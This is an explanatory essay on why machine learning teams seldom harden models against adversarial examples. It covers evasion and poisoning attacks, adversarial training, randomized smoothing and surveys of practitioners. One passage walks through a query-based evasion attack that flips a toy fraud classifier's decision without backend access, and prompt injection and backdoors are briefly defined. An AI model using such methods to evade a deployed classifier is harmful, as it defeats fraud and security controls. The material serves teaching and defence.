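# Why machine learning teams rarely use adversarially robust methods

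## Adversarial attacks, hardened models and what hardening asks of a team

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine learning models work, and of defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, models that assign an input such as a photograph, an email or a program file to one of several classes. Practitioners, the people who build, train or run models for an organisation, usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. A model with high clean accuracy can still be very easy to fool. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, each in whichever direction hurt the model most, raised the error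 rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this way.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Sending such inputs to a finished model is an evasion attack. The idea is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites work on spam filters from 2004. It dates the general method to 2013, when two groups independently used a model's gradients to compute the most harmful change.

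A poisoning attack comes earlier, during training. The attacker manipulates the training data so that the finished model is faulty. In one early demonstration, researchers padded spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail too. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and a language model that reads it for a user follows those instructions instead of doing the user's task. This works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call it indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user's own attempts to get round a model's rules. Like evasion, it attacks a finished model through its input. But the methods described below depend on a numerical limit on how far an altered input may depart from a normal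 one, and there is no obvious limit of this kind for planted text.

How much an evasion attack can achieve depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can change, which a threat model specifies. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A third approach is to compute the adversarial example on a substitute model and expect it to fool the target too. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this third approach the most realistic because companies guard their weights and can limit queries. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

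### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show the mechanism. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total, say "fraud" above zero and "legitimate" below. Take 100 features with a weight of 0.1 each, and an input with a score of 0.6. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.1 changes the score by

$$100 \times 0.1 \times (-0.1) = -1.0,$$

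so it drops from 0.6 to −0.4 and the decision flips. No single feature moved by more than 0.1, and no single move was worth more than 0.01 of score. (Anything above 0.06 per feature would have done.)

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule. If a model has $n$ features whose weights have an average size of $m$, and an attacker changes each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its weight makes harmful, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features.

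Random noise of the same size is close to harmless. If a separate coin toss decided whether each of the 100 features went up or down by 0.1, the effects would mostly cancel. The score would typically move by about 0.1, and it would fall below zero less than once in a billion tries. So a team can test on noisy data for years and never run into the problem. Training on noisy data doesn't help much. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the models still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a model trained without noise.

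Researchers disagree about how far this picture applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around any input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by computing exactly where a network's output bends along a line, and found more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that not every linear classifier is vulnerable. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change is enough to alter the predicted class when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. The example therefore shows how small changes can add up, but it probably does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

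### From standard training to adversarial training

Standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ (the model's weights) that minimise the average error on unaltered data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct class, and $L$ the loss, a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is in practice an average over the training examples. This formula does not require the model to give the same answer at points near $x$.

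Adversarial training changes the formula so that it does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ to each example that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ so that even this worst loss is low on average. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of a change, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size that the attacker is assumed to use. For images, the usual choice is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. If the true worst loss at an input is low, no change within the budget can fool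 the model on that input, however the attacker searches for one.

For the linear classifier above, one can solve the inner problem by hand. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst change shifts any score by 1.0, so adversarial training amounts to subtracting 1.0 from the score of every fraudulent example and adding 1.0 to the score of every legitimate one before computing the loss. A fraud with a score of 0.6 now counts as a mistake. Training has to push such scores above 1.0 or shrink the weights so that the worst change has less effect. This shortcut doesn't work for a deep network, so training has to search for the worst change to each example.

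The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they set a budget of 8 and ran the attack for seven steps of size 2. One training step then goes as follows.

1. Start: take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within its budget, so that every pixel value lies within 8 of the original. A value of 120 might become 125.
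2. Ascend: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, while the weights stay fixed, and move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The 125 becomes 127, and a step later 129.
3. Project back: wherever a value has strayed more than 8 from the original, return it to the limit. The 129 becomes 128. Repeat the last two operations until the attack has taken its seven steps.
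4. Update the weights: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, on the attacked images with their correct labels, and take one ordinary training step downhill.

Each update in adversarial training changes the model's weights, so the attack has to start over for the next batch. One update takes about eight passes through the network, compared with one in standard training.

Two parts of this procedure are supported more by experiment than by proof. The first is that the weight update treats the attacked image as a fixed input, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss still fell steadily. The second is that PGD might miss the worst change. To check, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around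 each of several images and found that it ended at very similar losses each time. A much worse change is therefore hard to find with gradients, though one could still exist.

Training on a one-step attack takes less computation than training on PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues used such an attack, the fast gradient sign method, in the first practical version of adversarial training. The method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. This training cut a digit classifier's error on one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when $\varepsilon$ was large, networks trained on one-step examples resisted only those examples and had no robustness to PGD.

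### Randomized smoothing, a certified defence

After adversarial training, a tester can report that the attacks tried so far have failed, and no more than that. A certified defence proves that no change within the perturbation budget can alter a given prediction. Randomized smoothing is the main example that works on large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. Take any classifier, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times over, and return the class that the classifier picks most often. If it picks the winner with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

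$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the outcome, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so a lopsided vote survives it. In the linear example with $\sigma = 0.5$, about 88.5% of noisy copies keep a positive score, and the formula gives $R = 0.6$. That is exactly the distance to the decision boundary; the attack that flipped the decision had length 1.0. For a neural network nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the method estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds with a high probability that the user sets in advance.

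On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%. These distances are small, since a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change 1,000 pixels by 8 each on the 0–255 scale. The original method also requires training the underlying classifier from scratch to cope with the noise, while later variants such as *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) adapt an existing model.

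### What a team has to add

Hardening is any change to a model or its training that makes it more robust to adversarial examples. For a team that already has data, a training script and a test set, the additions are roughly these:

- A threat model. Someone has to write down who might attack and what they could change, and the answer may lie outside what the methods cover. Vassilev and colleagues mention a man who, according to US prosecutors, got fake driving licences past a face recognition service with the help of wigs. A limit of 8 per pixel does not describe a wig.
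- A perturbation budget and a distance to measure it by. Image researchers have conventions: RobustBench, a public benchmark of hardened models, allows 8/255 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Network traffic and program files are harder, because many numerically small changes produce an input that could not exist.
- An attack for training, with its number and size of steps. If it is too weak, the model resists only that attack. If it is too strong for a small network, training can collapse, and Mądry and colleagues saw such networks assign every input to the same class.
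- A stronger attack for testing. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it means little without the attack's name. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. RobustBench uses a standard attack called AutoAttack. A new defence needs an adaptive attack as well; one research team broke 13 published defences that way.
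- More computing, both for the attack inside every training step and for the larger networks that robust classification seems to need.
- More data. The model has to be right throughout a neighbourhood of each input, which is more to learn from the same examples. There is also robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy on test data when adversarial training continues too long, so the team has to track robust accuracy during training and know when to stop.
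- A choice between clean and robust accuracy. Among the public CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues collected, hardened ones averaged 87.72% clean accuracy and the others 94.02%, a rough comparison because the two groups differ in more than their training. Somebody has to decide whether the protection is worth the loss.

Few teams seem to harden their models. Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), and only one had implemented any defence. There are six competing explanations. Practitioners may not know about the threat, or nobody in their organisation may be responsible for it. Common libraries may not offer the methods, and ordinary datasets may be too small or too poor to support them. Hardening may give too little protection for what it requires, or most systems may not need it.

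## The view that practitioners do not know the threat

On this view, teams don't harden their models because the people who train them have never heard of adversarial examples or can't tell whether their own model is exposed. This is more plausible than it first seems, because ordinary work on a model almost never reveals the problem. Neither high accuracy on clean data nor a test on noisy data reveals it. A successful evasion attack leaves what looks like a normal request and answer in the log, whereas a bug in ordinary software usually causes a crash or a complaint that somebody investigates. A practitioner who doesn't already know about adversarial examples may therefore never come across one at work, and a team with no recorded failures has little reason to look for them.

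If the view is right, most practitioners do not know the threat, and those who know it harden their models noticeably more often. There is decent evidence on the first point but much less on the second.

### What practitioners knew when researchers asked

Four research teams asked practitioners directly. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations (*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, 2020). Boenisch, Battis and colleagues ran an online survey (*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, 2021). Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues had people draw their own system and mark where someone might attack it (*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, 2022). Mink and colleagues held the 21 interviews mentioned above.

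| Study | Who took part | How the researchers chose or found them | When | Result on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations | Organisations with fairly mature machine learning, no start-ups | Published 2020 | 5 of 28 had working knowledge |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 people, most of them in Europe | Unpaid, through a public link on LinkedIn, Reddit and elsewhere | July to October 2020 | 24% had heard of none of four attacks |
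| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at European firms with under 200 staff | Start-up databases and personal contacts, with a €20 voucher | April to July, probably 2020 | 5 of 15 brought up no such attack until asked |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 people on five continents | A paid job on Upwork, a site for freelancers | Published 2023 | Nearly half did not know the field |

(Bieringer and colleagues date their interviews to 2019, but they also write that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to hold the interviews remotely, so 2020 is more likely.)

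Kumar and colleagues open by reporting that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Their results section gives 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. The larger figure probably counts those three as lacking tools. Both figures measure tools, and an organisation can know a threat well without having tools against it. The table's figure of 5 in 28 is more relevant here, and it is surprisingly low for this sample, since 22 of the organisations worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and government, and ten of those were cybersecurity firms. One security analyst, busy with phishing and malware, thought that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

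The same interviews suggest that people who worry about attacks on machine learning mostly worry about attacks other than evasion. When the researchers asked 28 organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten of the 29 answers were poisoning, six were model theft and only two were adversarial examples. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing address evasion, so an organisation could be quite alarmed about the security of its models and have no particular interest in either method.

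Boenisch and colleagues told visitors at the outset that their survey was about security and privacy awareness, and did not pay participants. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. Those who finished were probably more interested in security than their colleagues, a bias the researchers expected and accepted. The figure of 24% for those who had heard of none of the attacks is therefore likely to be low. More than half of the respondents had heard of each attack. The survey explained each one in about a sentence, so people who didn't recognise a name could still tick "familiar".

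Mink and colleagues took care to avoid this bias. Their job offer paid $89 for a 90-minute interview and did not mention security. Each interview began with the person's training and current project, to see whether anyone would raise security unprompted, and came to adversarial machine learning only at the end. This is the best design of the four for measuring what practitioners know, though the participants were all freelancers aged 23 to 37, and the researchers decline to generalise from them. Their question was also harder, because they asked about the field by name and had people explain it. Some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic data.

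Probably between a quarter and a half of practitioners had never heard of these attacks when the researchers asked, and the share was likely closer to half among people with no special interest in security. That is a large share, but not most. The data are getting old, since even the newest of the four studies came out in August 2023.

Quotations from these studies also need careful reading. Boenisch and colleagues took their title from a participant who had never thought about securing machine learning systems, "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems". The participant had a good reason, and better information about attacks probably would not have changed anything.

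### Why the subject seldom reaches them

Machine learning produces far more new material than anyone can read, so practitioners have to choose what to learn. Mink and colleagues found that they mostly learn what a project, an employer or a degree requires, and that these requirements almost never included adversarial machine learning.

Only one of the 21 participants, a data scientist in defence, could recall being assigned a task that involved adversarial attacks. That team faced real adversaries, but its clients still didn't ask for protection, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that such attacks occur. Several participants said that in commercial work, clients or managers set the requirements, and that those people probably knew and cared even less about the attacks than practitioners did.

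Compliance training covered passwords, phishing and access to data. Some participants had taken proper security courses, usually because a client required a certificate, but none of these courses dealt with attacks on models. The researchers knew of no certificate that covered such attacks.

Three participants had studied machine learning security at university, all in master's programmes. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. No participant had come across the subject in an online course, although many, especially those without a technical degree, had learned machine learning that way. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 30% said that university had contributed to what they knew about the security and privacy of machine learning, while 73.5% said that practice had. Awareness was most strongly associated with how long someone had worked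 with machine learning (a correlation of 0.36) and had no detectable association with the level of their degree.

Several of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had learned about adversarial examples only by chance, from podcasts, Reddit or blog posts. One had heard a podcast about people who get around image detection, and doubted that the subject would have come up otherwise. Such sources tend to focus on the attack and leave out the remedy. On other subjects, practitioners often read something more thorough after a blog post, but no one reported doing so for adversarial examples. The next step would often be a research paper, and the data scientist in defence guessed that perhaps one practitioner in ten can read those. Only that data scientist had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security, so asking a colleague didn't help the others either.

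This explains quite well how a competent person can work in the field for years without learning about evasion, but it doesn't establish that the omission is a mistake. Employers and universities leave out many things that few people need, and if most models face no attacker, universities are right to cover other topics in their machine learning courses. The absence of evasion from courses and requirements is consistent both with practitioners overlooking a real threat and with most of them not facing one.

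### Knowing of the attacks but misjudging them

The view also covers people who have heard of the attacks but can't assess them, and the evidence for this part is better. Only one of the 21 people had deliberately tested a model against adversarial attacks, and none monitored a model for them. They all evaluated models, but with measures such as precision and recall, which, like clean accuracy, describe performance on ordinary data. One data scientist invited colleagues to feed the model anything they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or convoluted sentences. These are sensible tests for accidental failures, but people typing odd inputs by hand are unlikely to find a change that an attacker would compute. For monitoring, one engineer's team sometimes compared current data with data from a month earlier, which could expose many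 poisoned records but would almost certainly miss a few altered requests.

That engineer, P15, is also the clearest case of a misjudged threat in the paper by Mink and colleagues. P15 worked for a contracting firm that let outside software send inputs to its models and receive predictions through an interface. P15 had heard of adversarial examples and considered them a concern in principle, but believed that an attack "can only happen on the backend of our company". P15 reasoned that an attacker would have to break in deeply enough to modify the firm's data, and that the firm would then have bigger problems.

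This is a fair description of one kind of poisoning attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker needs to change only their own request, which the firm has invited them to send. Suppose the interface leads to the earlier linear fraud classifier, which has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and returns only "fraud" or "legitimate". The attacker has one transaction that the model flags (score 0.6) and one that it lets through (score −0.5), but doesn't know the scores or the weights.

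1. Find the boundary: send a transaction halfway between the two and see which answer comes back. Then halve the remaining gap in the same way. After seven queries, the gap is less than 0.01 of score wide, so the attacker holds a flagged transaction that scores just above zero.
2. Test each feature: starting from that transaction, lower one feature by 0.1 and send the result. This moves the score by 0.01. If the answer flips to "legitimate", lowering that feature helps the attacker, and if it doesn't, raising it would. Doing this for every feature takes 100 queries.
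3. Attack: return to the original flagged transaction and move every feature by 0.1 in the helpful direction. The score drops from 0.6 to −0.4, and the fraud goes through.

The attack takes 108 queries, and the attacker never accesses the backend. A deep network is harder to attack because the direction that helps the attacker shifts as the input changes, so the attacker has to keep measuring it. Limiting the number of queries would also slow the attack. But the defenses P15 was counting on, secret weights and good server passwords, do not stop this kind of attack.

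Mink and colleagues conclude that P15's system was vulnerable. They are probably right, although they did not attack it. Even if it was vulnerable, an attacker might not have gained anything by exploiting it.

Some of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed made the same mistake. One, who worked in healthcare, thought that evasion would require someone to know exactly how the company deployed its model and which keys it used. A coworker thought that an attacker would have to log in to one of the company's computers to find out whether a given record had been in the training data. A third participant, in retail, said that poisoning would mean getting through Google's cloud infrastructure, when the attacker could have uploaded bad data as a user. All three treated the model like any other program on a server, which is safe as long as intruders stay out. That rule works for a lot of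 software, so it isn't surprising that two separate groups of practitioners applied it to models.

A short explanation, such as a paragraph in annual security training, may not be enough to correct practitioners' misconceptions about adversarial machine learning. Towards the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues defined the term and gave several examples. Some participants then formed the same misconceptions, which only a detailed discussion cleared up.

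Practitioners can also underestimate how well their models are protected. Of the 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues, 8 mentioned something that makes attacks on a model harder, such as a person who checks the output or regular retraining on uncertain cases. Most had added it for other reasons, and many did not know it made attacks harder. Asking practitioners whether they have implemented a defence may therefore understate how much protection exists, though these measures are usually much weaker than adversarial training.

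The data in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) do not support its apparent finding that a background in security makes people concerned about adversarial attacks, while a background in machine learning does not. Such a contrast would support the view that practitioners do not know the threat, since machine learning people build most models. The study surveyed 12 professionals, recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for alumni of the researchers' university. It measured concern by asking how relevant security is to machine learning. One of the seven people with some education in security chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without, so if anything, those without it were more concerned.

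Kakkad and colleagues also made an error in applying Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as unlikely as the observed one, assuming that background and opinion are unrelated. The paper gives only the probability of the observed result, which makes an association look stronger than it is. The full sums are about 0.80 for experience in security, 0.07 for education in security and 0.07 for education in machine learning, so none falls below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The figure for education in security would have been 0.01 if one particular respondent with that education had answered "moderately" instead of "extremely", so the sample is too sensitive to single answers to show who worries about attacks and who doesn't.

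### Whether the concern of executives reaches the people who train models

Executives, at least, appear to know about the threat. The consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries for its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), and attacks on AI systems came first among the threats that organisations are least prepared to address. Press accounts differ on how many thought so. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the security and technology executives put such attacks among their five largest gaps, while *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 52% called them the biggest gap. The first account is more plausible, because more than half of respondents would rarely pick the same threat from a long list as their first choice.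 It would also resemble the method of PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, which had leaders name their top three. Attacks on cloud services and connected products led that survey with about a third of leaders each, so some of the rise to 52% may come from counting five places instead of three.

"Attacks on AI systems" is a broad label. An executive who worries that a prompt injection will make an assistant leak confidential email would choose it, but might never have thought about the company's fraud classifier. Adversarial attacks in the narrower sense came up separately. Markovic reports that more than half of the leaders asked about AI-enabled attacks put altered inputs that make a system answer wrongly in their top five. Organisations' plans for dealing with the threat are less specific. Muncaster lists the leading priorities for AI as governance (42%), "platform hardening" (38%)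 and supply chain security (35%), and a company could carry out all three without changing how it trains any of its models.

This concern could reach practitioners through project requirements. Practitioners learn what their projects require, and managers, who now seem to be worried, set many of those requirements. If managers added this concern to project specifications, one of the main obstacles that Mink and colleagues describe would disappear. It's hard to tell whether this is happening, because PwC surveyed leaders, and the four studies of practitioners came out between three and six years before its survey.

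One finding from the Microsoft interviews gives some reason for doubt. Many of the security analysts whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the algorithms in TensorFlow, PyTorch and similar libraries had already withstood adversarial attacks, because large companies had published them. An executive who takes the problem to a security team with that belief may come away reassured. (The leaders in PwC's survey also disagreed about who is accountable for AI risk in the first place.)

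The figures above don't apply to developers who build products on language models, whom none of the four research teams set out to study. Mink and colleagues required participants to have experience with predictive models, and the other teams did their fieldwork in about 2020 or earlier, before such products were common. These developers may well know about prompt injection but not that someone can evade a classifier through its public interface, or the reverse.

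### Whether people who knew would defend their models

The view implies that many more practitioners would harden their models if they all understood evasion, and this is the step with the weakest support.

The interviews by Mink and colleagues put a rough limit on how much ignorance can explain. If nearly half of the 21 people did not know the field, at least 11 did, and at most one of those had implemented a defence. Something else must have held back the other ten or more. A defender of the view can answer that these people knew too little for it to count. P15 had heard of adversarial examples but drew the wrong conclusion, and the three who had met the subject at university couldn't describe a remedy. This answer is good up to a point, but it lets one say of anybody who hasn't hardened a model that they don't properly understand the threat, and then no finding could count against the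 view.

A fairer test would look at practitioners who attacked their own model, saw it fail and then had to decide what to do. Mink and colleagues found only one person who had tested a model at all. Boenisch and colleagues may have found more, since they give a figure of 10% to 20% for each of their four attacks. But they describe these people in their text as having implemented the attack, for example to test a defence, and in their description of the questionnaire as having implemented measures against it. The figures can't be used as a test until it is clear which description is correct.

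Their other results are mostly evidence against the view. Few respondents had used adversarial training, but more knew about it, so ignorance of the method doesn't explain why some of them hadn't used it. And 65% rated the security of their models as important or very important, but this rating was almost unrelated to how much they knew (a correlation of 0.07). If learning about the threat made people take it seriously, the two should be correlated. The researchers point out that the survey's opening text may have nudged everyone towards "important", which would partly hide a real connection. Mink and colleagues also cite a survey in which prior knowledge of machine learning security did influence how concerned practitioners were, though concerned practitioners don't necessarily harden their models.

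The study by Kumar and colleagues comes closer to testing what people do once someone has explained the problem. The interviewers went through a list of attacks with each organisation. All 28 organisations agreed that the security of AI systems mattered to their business, and interest was high, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

Individual reactions varied. After hearing the definition, one engineer told Mink and colleagues that the subject was important and that they would look for courses on it. Another considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields" and did not want to learn more. Of the 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues, six felt unsure of themselves once the subject came up, and many asked about defences after the interview. But seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability. One of the seven was the healthcare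 practitioner who thought that evasion would require the company's keys. The same person also couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Correcting the first belief would have left the second in place, and the second may be right. (It isn't right everywhere. A participant in cybersecurity had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for semi-automated fraud.)

The data scientist in defence shows how hard it is to separate these causes. This person, alone among the 21, had an assigned task that involved the subject and expert colleagues to ask, but also said that such attacks came up "all the time". The data scientist therefore had knowledge, support and a real enemy, and quite possibly had the knowledge because of the enemy.

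Teaching can change attitudes, at least in the short term. Kakkad and colleagues had 15 students try two security puzzles, one of which required them to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated than before. However, the students were volunteers who were already enthusiastic about security, and the researchers didn't follow up on whether any of them later protected a model.

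The closest thing to an experiment on behaviour comes from ordinary software. Boenisch and colleagues summarise two studies by Naiakshina and colleagues, who gave programming tasks to 20 computer science students and surveyed 40. Students who knew about security practices did not reliably write secure code, and the use of security measures rose significantly only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. The parallel with machine learning teams is loose because these were students writing conventional programs. If it holds, a practitioner who learns all about adversarial examples will still tend to train the usual model until someone asks for a robust one.

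## The view that nobody is responsible for hardening or rewarded for it

On this view, a team can understand evasion attacks well and still train its models the usual way, because hardening is nobody's job, no client asks for it, and it competes with deadlines and accuracy targets. This would explain why at least ten of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had not implemented a defence even though they knew the field.

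On this view, teams leave models unhardened because they are marked down for the lost accuracy and get no credit for the attacks prevented. Suppose that hardening a company's fraud classifier makes it slightly worse on ordinary transactions, which costs the company $100,000 a year, but prevents evasion attacks that would cost $300,000. The company would gain $200,000. But if managers judge the modelling team by clean accuracy, the team sees only a worse score, while the savings appear in another department's accounts. The model can therefore stay unhardened without anyone being careless.

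If the attacks would cost only $50,000, however, the team is right to leave the model alone, and putting someone in charge of its robustness should change nothing. So the view is right only if responsibility is unclear and there are also organisations that would gain from hardening but don't do it.

### Who looks after the model

Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed worked in organisations where one team gathers the data, another trains the model and a third handles security, with little contact between them. One data scientist trained on data from a client without knowing whether the data engineers had taken any security measures. A data engineer knew little about what the modellers needed. Some participants regarded their data as safe because it was internal, although they did not know how anyone had protected it.

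The separation between data engineers and modellers is a serious obstacle to defending against poisoning. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose, while the data team is still collecting records. The data team or the modellers have to stop it, but the wrong answers appear only once the model is in use. The modelling team can do adversarial training, which protects against evasion, on its own once it has a threat model. The separation therefore explains missing poisoning defences better than it explains missing protection against evasion.

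The gap between modellers and security staff matters for both. P08, a data scientist and manager in banking, described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. Yet P08 was not very worried about attacks on models, because P08 expected the security team to be the first line of defence. P08 made the same mistake as P15, since clients could query the models directly.

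When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for hardening, one participant said nobody was, and another said nobody cared about this in the companies where they had worked. Others each named a different role: the security programmer, web developers, "the security guys or the IT guys", and the owner of the company. The researchers point out that participants chose these roles regardless of whether the people in them knew anything about machine learning. Only one of the 21 participants reported a dedicated team for attacks on models.

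People hired through a freelancing site for a single project may see little of the rest of the organisation, so the isolation could look worse in this sample than it is elsewhere. But the sample probably doesn't fully explain it, because Bieringer and colleagues recruited in other ways and some of the practitioners they interviewed also passed responsibility to others.

A few people felt responsible without being told they were. One participant had removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right. But deleting a column of names takes little time and no special knowledge, so the same sense of duty probably wouldn't lead many people to take on adversarial training. Mink and colleagues recommend that companies assign responsibility explicitly and support enthusiasts, or "champions", within machine learning teams. They also cite research on ordinary software that found that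 relying on a designated security expert can encourage everyone else to leave security to that person.

### What hardening would compete with

Participants who discussed obstacles mentioned time, money and accuracy. P17, an engineer who worked on logistics predictions and text analysis, said that projects were too short to leave time or energy for defences. Another participant would have needed time just to understand the subject. P07, the data scientist in defence, estimated that adequate protection takes three or four very expensive specialists and "millions of dollars a year for all the resources".

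P11, whom Mink and colleagues list as a data analyst making macroeconomic forecasts for government finance, took the strictest position on accuracy. Speaking about a bank, P11 said that accuracy is very important because the bank doesn't want to lose money, and that "the security guys need to adopt, not the modelers". P11 also considered model security a job for security or IT staff. Those staff could filter inputs or limit queries, but they can't do adversarial training on a model that somebody else trains. If the modelers don't change how they train it either, adversarial training can't happen.

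P17 was more flexible and thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could otherwise bring down the whole project. For P17, the objection depends on how serious the threat is. It also depends on how much accuracy a team would lose, which P11 had probably never measured.

Only one of the 21 respondents had ever implemented a defence, so most of the complaints about time and cost are predictions by people who had never tried one. P07's estimate deserves more weight because P07 worked with specialists.

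P07's team is also the main counterexample to the idea that teams wait for a client to ask for hardening, because it imposed the requirement itself. So a team that has specialists and regularly sees attacks can harden its models without a client's request. However, organisations tend to appoint people to deal with problems they believe they have, so the lack of anyone in charge of hardening may result from a threat that is low, or looks low, rather than being a separate reason that teams rarely harden their models.

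Client demand does seem to get firms to act on other kinds of security. P15 had obtained certificates to convince large clients that the firm took data privacy seriously. The same clients could probably get a robust model if they insisted on one and paid for it.

For now, Mink and colleagues recommend lightweight monitoring rather than telling every company to harden its models. Monitoring doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, and it would give decision-makers some evidence of whether anyone is attacking. A company that followed this advice would have someone watching the model but might still decide against adversarial training.

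### What security chiefs report

For Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), the research firm Global Surveyz questioned senior security executives at 300 US companies with at least 3,000 employees in December 2025. In 56% of the companies, several teams shared responsibility for securing AI systems. The security team alone was responsible in 20%, IT or infrastructure in 16%, and application or research teams, which are the most likely to train models, in 2%. Only 1% of the executives said that nobody had defined who was responsible. These results don't necessarily contradict the interviews, because a data scientist can think nobody is responsible while an executive at the same company thinks responsibility is shared.

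Half of the executives named a lack of in-house expertise as one of their two biggest obstacles to securing AI. Limited knowledge of where the company uses AI came next (48%), followed by a lack of dedicated tools (36%) and unclear testing methods (30%). Only 17% named budget, which seems hard to reconcile with the complaints about cost in the interviews.

Part of the difference comes from the survey question, which let each executive choose only two obstacles. The published shares add up to 199%, or almost exactly two per person. The 17% leaves out any executive who ranked budget third, so it is a minimum for the share of companies that have trouble paying. The categories also overlap. P07 counted specialists as a cost, whereas an executive who can't find or afford them might well choose "lack of expertise". The companies surveyed spent an average of $2.48 million a year on cybersecurity,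 not counting salaries, so a team that costs "millions" would be a large expense even for them. Although half of the executives cited a lack of expertise, 64% planned to spend more on securing AI in 2026 without adding staff.

The respondents also have different jobs. A security chief can have money for AI security while a modelling team has a fixed budget and a six-week deadline. The low figure for budget is therefore weak evidence that money is no obstacle to hardening.

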